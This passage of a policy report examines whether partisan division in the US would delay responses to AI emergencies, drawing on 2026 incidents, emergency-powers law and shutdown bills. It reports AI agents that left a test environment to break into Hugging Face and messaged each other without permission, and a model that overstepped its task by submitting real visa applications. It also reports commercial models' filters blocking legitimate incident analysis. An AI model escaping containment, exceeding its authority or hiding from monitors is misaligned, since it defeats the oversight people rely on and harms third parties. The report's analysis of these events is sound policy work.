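The law that passes may differ from the limit. In the classroom version in the University of Georgia's *Pivotal Politics*, the legislator in the middle of the chamber writes the bill. If that legislator wants 50, the law is 20 before the warning and 50 after it.

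If the president vetoes the bill, supporters need 67 senators to override the veto. The sixty-seventh senator is less keen on strict rules than the sixtieth, and so has an ideal of 13 in this example. In the table, presidents who do not believe the warning are assumed to veto any new law, and those who do are assumed to sign whatever the Senate passes. The House would also have to agree.

| Who believes the warning | Sixtieth senator's ideal | Sixty-seventh senator's ideal | Strictest possible law |
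|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Sixtieth senator only | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Sixtieth senator and president | 35 | 13 | 60 |
| Both senators, but not the president | 35 | 30 | 50 |

In January 2027 both of these senators will be Republicans. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats have gained two seats since the early count and will hold 56. They will therefore need four Republicans to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. They could abolish the filibuster with 51 of their own votes, but Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) reports that at least four of the 56 publicly oppose abolition, and two more defections would defeat it. Abolition would do little for a bill that Trump opposes, since he could still veto it.

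A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates gridlock with family leave, a case in which the veto mattered more than the majority. Congress passed bills guaranteeing unpaid leave in 1990 and 1992, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed both. President Clinton signed a similar bill in February 1993, about two weeks after taking office.

Krehbiel criticises theories that put parties at the centre of lawmaking, according to the notes on his book at adambrown.info, and he thinks gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In his model, party division matters only if it pushes the pivotal senator's preferred policy away from the majority's or stops that senator believing a warning. If the president has called a warning a hoax, senators of his party have an obvious reason not to believe it.

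LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* argues that senators often fail to pass laws because they will not make the effort to win, rather than because a minority blocks them. This explanation fits AI policy in September 2026 fairly well, since several senators said that month that Republicans had not discussed it in depth at their weekly lunch. If LegBranch is right, an emergency could speed Congress up by making senators care, even if no senator's policy preferences changed.

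The model also leaves out time, and Senate procedure can take up a lot of it. When senators file a motion on Monday to end debate, they normally vote on it on Wednesday, and opponents can then insist on up to 30 more hours. The Senate can skip these steps only if no senator objects. In February 2018 Rand Paul of Kentucky held up a budget deal past midnight, and the government shut down for several hours before the deal passed by 71 to 28. Paul was a Republican defying Republican leaders, so this kind of delay can come from within the leaders' own party.

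### Waiting for the other side to pay

Legislators can agree that they must act and still delay. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) proposes an explanation for why governments let inflation and debt grow for years after everyone can see that they will have to raise taxes. It models the delay as a war of attrition, a contest in which the side that gives in first bears most of the cost.

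Each side knows how much waiting hurts it, but can only guess how much it hurts the other. Holding out a little longer is worthwhile if the chance that the other side will give in, multiplied by the gain if it does, is greater than the harm from the extra wait. As time passes without a concession, each side learns that waiting hurts its opponent less than it had hoped, until one gives in.

Suppose that repairs and compensation after an AI emergency will cost $10 billion. Democrats want the AI industry to pay, and Republicans want taxpayers to. The side that gives in accepts the larger share for the people it represents. The table shows how likely a concession by the other side must be each day to make another day's wait worthwhile. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the way that debt grows in the original model.)

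| How the sides divide the $10 billion | Gain if the other side gives in | Chance needed if waiting costs $0.5 billion a day | Chance needed if waiting costs $3 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | Nothing | Never worth waiting | Never worth waiting |
| 60–40 | $2 billion | 25% | Never worth waiting |
| 80–20 | $6 billion | 8% | 50% |

In Alesina and Drazen's model, the sides act at once when they share the cost equally, and they wait longer the more unequal the division is. Alesina and Drazen treat an unequal division as a sign of political polarisation, but they do not mean that people hold distant views or dislike each other. Even parties that loathed each other would act at once in the model if they shared the cost equally.

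The delay is shorter when waiting does more damage, but the damage has to become severe before either side gives in. Suppose a spreading intrusion costs each side $10 million on the first day and the damage doubles every six hours. By the start of the fourth day, each side has lost about $2.7 billion, and waiting another day would cost it more than the $6 billion it could hope to gain, so one of them gives in.

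Anything that makes a delay easier to bear prolongs it, as automatic wage increases did in countries with high inflation. Backup systems could do the same after an AI emergency, because legislators feel less pressure to act while hospitals are running on a substitute for the model the government switched off.

Alesina and Drazen draw their evidence from inflation crises. Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French franc in 1926 with a programme closely resembling his failed one of 1924, and Israel's government had earlier rejected many parts of its successful 1985 plan. Neither country used the delay to find a better policy. Germany ended its hyperinflation in November 1923, after legislators had let the government make fiscal policy by decree. A deadlocked Congress might likewise give a president sweeping powers over AI to avoid voting on the details, one of the outcomes civil libertarians fear.

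A later test across many countries, *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006), found that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, soon after taking office, and when one party held both the presidency and a large majority in the legislature. Executives that faced fewer constraints also acted more readily. The United States will have a divided government from January 2027, so most of the pressure to act would have to come from the emergency itself.

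All of this evidence concerns delays of months or years. The failed vote on the 2008 bank rescue is the closest American case on a scale of days, because many members of Congress who wanted the bill to pass hoped that others would cast the unpopular votes. For an AI emergency, the war of attrition model is a reasonable guess at how disputes over compensation and repairs would unfold. It hardly applies to the first night, when the president can order a shutdown without settling who will pay.

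### Carrying out orders

The Supreme Court held in 1997 that the federal government cannot compel state officials to carry out a federal programme. A president could order a company to switch off a model, but under this ruling could not make a governor's police guard the data centre or a state's technicians disconnect its computers. Governors cooperate willingly in most disasters, but those who have refused have often belonged to a different party from the president.

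In January 2024 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had the state's National Guard take over a park on the Mexican border and restrict the Border Patrol's access to it. The Supreme Court allowed federal agents to cut the razor wire Texas had laid along the river, but Texas kept laying more. Twenty-five Republican governors signed a statement supporting Abbott, and no Democrat did. In the dispute over the name "super intelligence", Governor Newsom issued his own order one day after Trump's. In both disputes a governor readily opposed a president of the other party, though a governor who fought over a word would not necessarily fight over a blackout.

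Governors guard their powers even from presidents of their own party, so their quarrels with a president are not always about party. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, President Bush, a Republican, asked Louisiana's Democratic governor, Kathleen Blanco, to let him take charge of her National Guard troops, and she refused. Haley Barbour, the Republican governor of neighbouring Mississippi, also kept control of his troops.

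States can also sue, and they tend to sue presidents of the other party. On 5 November 2021 the Biden administration issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. Republican-led states and several companies asked a federal appeals court to stop the rule, and the court suspended it the next day. Another appeals court revived it in December, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it by 6 to 3. Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed the three dissenters.

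A court is less likely to block an order in time if it takes effect at once. Trump took control of California's National Guard on 7 June 2025 over Newsom's objections, and troops reached Los Angeles the next day. A judge ruled against Trump on 12 June, but an appeals court suspended that ruling within hours. Biden's vaccine rule gave employers weeks to prepare, so judges could stop it before it changed much. An order to cut off a runaway model's computing power would be more like the Guard order. The company would probably obey or refuse before any judge had reviewed the case, so lawsuits would mainly affect how long the model stayed off.

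Companies may worry about political retaliation as well as the order itself. In 2025 Trump issued a series of orders against law firms that had employed or represented his opponents, threatening their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Nine firms made deals with the White House, promising a total of almost $1 billion in free legal work. Four others sued, and judges ruled in favour of all four. The firms that made deals could probably have won as well, but many of them did not want to risk a court case.

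An AI company that feared the administration would probably obey a shutdown order quickly, even one that its lawyers thought unlawful. But it would have less reason to report an incident, because the report could give hostile officials an excuse to punish it, perhaps with a ban like the one on Anthropic's models. A company on good terms with the White House might also delay, hoping that a phone call would make an order unnecessary. Both kinds of delay are inferences, and a company that successfully hid an incident would leave no record for researchers to study.

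The last step is getting households to comply. Partisan gaps in compliance are well documented for hurricanes and COVID-19, but in both cases people had to leave home or change their habits. Switching off a model at the data centre would require much less of them. Party affiliation would matter more if the government needed millions of people to stop using software already on their own computers.

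### Help from other governments

If a model had copied itself to servers in two other countries, the president could not order those servers shut down and would have to ask the foreign governments to act. They would consider whether to believe the warning and whether the United States would keep any promise it made in return.

A change of party has already altered several American commitments on AI. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, drew up a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, including tests for models that can copy themselves. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a former Biden adviser who said the code relied heavily on promises that companies had made to the Biden White House. At the G7 summit in June 2025, five months after Trump returned to office, the leaders issued a statement on AI that was mostly about prosperity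 and the adoption of AI. It did not contain the word "safety" or mention AI-powered biological threats.

Kraus considers the new administration a major cause of the change, but not the only one. In late 2023, France had already joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding requirements for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, though it had proposed extending the act to such models 18 months earlier. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company with connections in President Macron's party. Industry pressure and the fear of falling behind would probably have softened the G7's language somewhat whoever had won the American election.

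A partner country that expects American policy to change with the party in power should invest less in working with the United States. Suppose a country can link its alert system to the American one for $150 million and would gain $30 million a year from the link. Over six years it would gain $180 million, so the link is worth building. But if there is an even chance that a new president will cut the link after two years, the expected gain falls to $120 million, and the link is no longer worth building. No study has measured whether governments discount American promises on AI this way.

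On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security without the US government. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) supports rapid alert systems and the sharing of information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, while the Dutch page, published a day later, lists nine, including Japan and the United Kingdom. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains the difference.

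Three large American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are on both lists and have thus made a public promise about shutdowns alongside foreign leaders. The United States government is on neither list, so in an emergency a French official might find it easier to call OpenAI than the White House.

The promise may have little effect. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting and agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text doesn't specify how quickly a government should answer a request to switch off a server.

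Two weeks later, in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for firmer measures. He urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). By contrast, the agreement that Trump and technology executives had signed in September dealt mainly with self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

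Even a president who liked Guterres's plan would face a difficult choice between a treaty and an executive agreement. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so from January at least 11 Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats if every senator voted. An executive agreement needs no vote and could be ready in weeks, but the next president could abandon it just as easily, so partners would have more reason to discount it than a treaty.

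The United States still cooperates with other countries on some AI risks. In November 2026 it agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Both parties worry about rivalry with China, so the partners have less reason to expect the next president to drop this agreement. The agreement might help if a foreign intelligence service tried to steal a model's weights, but it would do little against a runaway model on Chinese servers.

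### When delay prevents a mistake

In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The following month President Ford, a Republican, asked for enough vaccine for every American, and the Democratic Congress provided the money within weeks. By the summer nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. Some scientists wanted to store the vaccine until somebody did, but the programme went ahead. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme in December, after some recipients developed a paralysing illness. The parties had cooperated well, but the epidemic they were preparing for never came.

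Opponents of an order can be useful even if they do not belong to the other party. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, warning that a loss of steel would endanger troops fighting in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June by 6 to 3, although he and Franklin Roosevelt, both Democrats, had appointed all nine justices. The steelworkers then went on strike for seven weeks, but the military disaster Truman had predicted did not follow.

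Scepticism is most useful when the order is expensive. If a prompt halt would prevent $10 billion of damage in a real emergency, then of the two people who heard the same warning, the one who puts the chance at 50% should accept a halt that costs up to $5 billion. The doubter, at 14%, should accept one that costs up to about $1.4 billion. They will reasonably disagree about a month-long shutdown of every frontier model. But both should agree to switch off one model for three days if that costs $500 million, and a doubter who still refuses has some reason other than the low chance of an emergency.

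Party conflict is a poor way to identify bad orders if politicians oppose nearly everything the other side does. Suppose an opposition party objects to 9 out of 10 mistaken orders and 8 out of 10 sound ones. It will catch most of the mistakes, but a judge or company executive will learn almost nothing from its objection about whether a particular order is mistaken.

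## Whether party division slowed the response to AI incidents in 2026

Three AI incidents in 2026 called for a fast response: the arrival in April of a model with dangerous hacking skills, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, and the discovery of serious flaws in widely used web software in October. None of them caused mass harm. Party division was not the main cause of delay in any of the three, although there were few occasions when it could have been.

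| | Claude Mythos Preview | Break-in at Hugging Face | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Early April: Anthropic unveils the model but limits access | 9–13 July | By October: researchers find two critical flaws |
| Disclosure | Early April | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 21 October, with the repairs |
| First executive step | By early May: new testing agreements | By 23 July: a briefing for the president's science adviser | Repairs did not depend on one |
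| First bill | Drafts in circulation by June | By 23 July | Repairs did not depend on one |
| Federal law by 4 December | None | None | None |
| Main causes of delay | The president's position and industry resistance | Late detection by OpenAI, then the president's position | Little visible delay |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies because it was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. When Anthropic proposed widening access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds, Platformer reports. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI by 5 May. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

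A formal order took longer. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe a leaked draft that was about as mild as a serious response could be. Developers could choose to show the government a model before release, and one clause ruled out any compulsory licence. The White House still called off the signing on 21 May, after David Sacks and others had lobbied against it by telephone. The ceremony was about three hours away, and some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington.

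Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the main change was to cut the maximum period of early government access from 90 days to 30. The objectors had therefore delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review. Their opponents were mostly other Trump supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked the president to make testing compulsory.

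The 12 days were only about a fifth of the eight weeks between the model's unveiling and the order. Much of the rest probably went to drafting the order and persuading an administration that took office opposed to safety tests.

The government acted much faster in June. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single firm that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models the same day. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief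 executive, had warned the White House.

The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Rinehart (2026) in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*.

The June ban shows that an administration can restrict a model within a day without asking Congress. But it had to use export law, and American customers lost a product because the government was worried about foreign customers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law covers the mere use of a model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the government had not settled who should make such decisions or what evidence should trigger them.

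### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

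OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of its teams had already seen agents using the internet and leaving each other messages without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

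Safety rules at AI companies also hindered the response. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' filters blocked the material because it contained attack commands. Its staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

This attack was over before politicians heard of it, so they could not have slowed its containment. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

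The law was little help in July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged the incident to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. The export power would probably have been little use either, since it restricts foreigners' access to a model but does not stop American staff from running it. The June executive order dealt with models that companies were preparing to release, and this model was not one of them. The researcher Helen Toner had pointed out this gap in June, telling Axios that unreleased models could also be misused or leak and that it would be better to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

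Members of Congress proposed bipartisan bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed giving the federal government the power to shut down dangerous models. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, pressed for a September committee session on another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and wanted to add language on containing models.

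More than four months after the disclosure, none of these bills had become law. Trump's opposition was the biggest obstacle. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed legislation at the end of September. Speaker Johnson said at the time that advances in AI had made the House's earlier bipartisan recommendations obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach.

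The election calendar added to the delay. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill in mid-September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until AI safeguards had passed. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone.

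Trump's position is hard to separate from party division. Republican leaders decided which bills got a vote, and they had little to gain from disagreeing with him publicly weeks before an election. That is a kind of party loyalty, but it is different from refusing to work with Democrats, and several Republicans were working with them willingly. Four months is also a short time for Congress, which often spends years on technical bills that face little opposition.

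### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to check its code found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

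Researchers, programmers and website owners made most of the repairs without needing a vote or an order. Neither party had a reason to oppose the repairs. Trump's June order had told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, so the government at least had a body designed for such a case.

This is an encouraging example of private coordination, but everybody involved wanted the same thing, since a website owner who installs a repair gets a safer website. An AI company that shuts down its best model loses money and may lose customers to competitors, so it has a reason to wait and see whether the danger is real.

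### What the administration built

Between August and November the administration assembled a system for handling AI incidents, mostly out of voluntary agreements with the companies.

On 4 August officials went through the testing framework required by the June order with companies, but they did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies outside the process did not know what the rules were. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports complaints from smaller developers and critics' fear that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start.

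On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group on the right, and the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats. The next day CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. A Semafor columnist agreed that secrecy does not inspire confidence, but thought the government had little to hide yet because methods for testing these models were so immature.

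In a public accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, stop them from hacking other people's systems, hire outside assessors and have a board committee at each company review progress. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, faced an incident almost immediately. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice version of a government form, had found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself informed the government. The applications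 were submitted in May and August, and the public learned of them in October.

The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. But the guidelines that federal agencies issued the next day were voluntary.

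By mid-November the task force had changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, because the threat of penalties might discourage them from sharing information. The change was sensible, but advice to federal agencies does not protect a company from private lawsuits, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) says that in October the White House was counting on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubted that existing law covered agents acting on their own.

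*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the September accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to the announcement quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

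Lawmakers have criticised the White House's approach as improvised. In July Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" in its vetting of models, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers attacked the "ad-hoc" strategy again in August. Criticism has also come from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, where Rinehart calls the approach an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies must satisfy secret standards.

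The administration's defenders reply that nobody knows enough to write good permanent rules. One of them, Alm, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI carried substantial risks, but that the administration did not want "the bureaucrats to define this space" when even the smartest people could not tell where the technology was going. Vice President Vance also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

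Flexibility has some value. The task force reversed its reporting policy within about a month, which Congress could hardly have done with a statute. But flexibility is much less useful in an emergency, when people need to know in advance whom to call and which orders are lawful. On 26 May, 17 days before the letter to Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

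### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, so the government might need its help in an emergency, but the two were in conflict for much of 2026. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

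The government argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that decides which missions its product may serve, and that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery is itself a security risk. Anthropic argues that it asked for two limited assurances and that the government punished it for speaking publicly about them.

Each side has won in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2 to 1, accepting the security argument. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

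The dispute is between the Trump administration and Anthropic rather than between the two parties, although leading Republicans have accused Anthropic of helping Democrats' causes. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, wrote during the June ban that the animosity was growing and that both sides seemed to be making things worse (*Leviathan Waking*, Hyperdimensional).

So far the conflict has not visibly slowed Anthropic's cooperation. The company obeyed the June letter within hours, signed the September accord and reported the visa applications. It may have cooperated because it could not risk another fight. More worryingly, the conflict could discourage cooperation that the law does not require, such as an engineer calling an official early about something odd. Officials who regard Anthropic as an adversary might also be slow to believe its warnings or accept its help.

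### What three incidents can settle

Three cases are too few to rule out party division as a serious cause of delay. If it badly delayed one AI emergency in three, there would still be about a 30% chance (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3) of seeing no such delay in three incidents.

The year was also an easy test, because Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, which left Democrats few ways to obstruct the executive. Nobody asked a Democratic governor to enforce a shutdown, and no household had to change its behaviour. We can learn something from the incidents about detection and presidential decisions, but very little about the later stages of a response, where distrust between the parties should matter more. From January 2027 Democratic-led committees will be able to withhold money and demand documents, so the response to an incident of the same size could be different.

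The events of 2026 most strongly support the view that a few powerful people stand in the way. Executives and investors got an order postponed and weakened although much of Trump's own coalition wanted it. But they did not stop it, and if the report about Jassy is right, a call from an executive also helped bring about the year's fastest restriction on a model. Private access to the president can speed up a response as well as block it. Trump's own dislike of regulation, which predated the calls, also mattered.

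Some people expect a visible emergency to override party divisions over AI. They were right that a president can act quickly without Congress, but there is less evidence that the parties would unite. The July break-in led to bipartisan bills within two days, but eight weeks later Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Those who predict unity can fairly reply that few voters had noticed any harm, so the kind of emergency they mean has not happened yet.

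The events of July counted against the administration's version of the view that the alarm is overstated. Sacks argued that developers understand their systems best, yet OpenAI learned of the attack after its victim did. The PHP repairs are better evidence for leaving things to the private sector. The lack of mass harm so far is consistent with Sacks's doubts about predictions of disaster, but it is not strong evidence for them, because a warning about what agents might do next year does not predict harm by now.

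The civil-liberties objection was much stronger. The government cut off a product for 18 days without publishing its evidence, then restored it on terms that give officials a say in future releases. The Commerce Department may have had good reasons, but Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and outsiders could not tell whether the cutoff was a security measure or a reprisal.

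## Emergency powers written in advance

Congress could settle the government's emergency powers over AI before an emergency, when neither party knows which of them will use the powers. Legislators would then have a reason to write rules they would accept if their opponents used them. Once an emergency has started, they know who is asking for the power and which company it will affect. In an opinion piece, Ted Lieu, the Democrat who wrote a shutdown bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, gave a practical reason for acting early, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

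In December 2026, the parties know that Trump would hold any new emergency power until January 2029, but not who would hold it after that. Democrats would at first be giving the power to a president they distrust. If it lasted eight years, he would hold it for about two and unknown successors for the other six. Congress could delay the start until 2029, which would be fairer but would leave the country without the power for two dangerous years. Alternatively, Congress could limit the power so tightly that even a hostile president could do little harm with it.

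### What a president can already do

Trump's claim in September that he already had "tremendous" power over AI companies is true for some emergencies and doubtful for others.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency, which unlocks powers that Congress has placed in other statutes. The Brennan Center has counted well over 100 of these powers. The Act itself contains no power over AI.

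The emergency law presidents use most often is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and it lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the president could use IEEPA against the thieves and anyone who did business with them. IEEPA is poorly suited to a runaway American model, because the threat starts at home and the developer is American. Government lawyers could argue that copies on foreign servers create a foreign interest, but a judge might disagree. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and an AI company could try the same argument.

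The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly for getting things made. It lets the government require companies to fill its orders first and demand information about an industry, as Biden did with AI safety tests in 2023. A president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep masks and gloves in the country. A president might try to use it to allocate a cloud company's computers away from a runaway model, but using a law about supplying the military to shut something down would be a stretch.

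Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closer to an off switch, because it lets a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war close facilities for wire communication. That might cover the cables into a data centre, though closing them would also cut off everyone else who used the data centre.

No single statute covers all three hypothetical emergencies described near the beginning of this report. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that lawmakers had left AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. This gap may not matter on the first night, because a frightened developer would probably do as the president asked, but it would matter if the company refused or if the order had to last long enough for a court to examine it.

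### Why Congress struggles to end an emergency

Under the original National Emergencies Act, a majority of both chambers could end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court made this unworkable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service had decided not to deport him. A statute let either chamber of Congress overturn such decisions, and the House overturned this one. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

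Congress amended the act in 1985 to comply. Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Twelve Republican senators voted for the resolution. Trump vetoed it, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force, because every president since has renewed it.

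*Chadha* restricts how Congress can take back a power, but Congress can still grant one for a short, fixed period. If a statute makes a shutdown order lapse after 30 days unless Congress extends it, either chamber can let the order end by not approving an extension, which restores most of the control legislators lost in the 1983 decision.

### The bills in Congress

Two House bills from July 2026 set out shutdown powers in full. They are the Lieu–Moran *AI Kill Switch Act* and *The FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan.

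| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model has resisted shutdown, hidden from monitors, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
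| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days for a final one, renewable |
| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours, with an answer in five days | Within 10 days, with a hearing and an answer in 30 days |
| Appeal to a court | Within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

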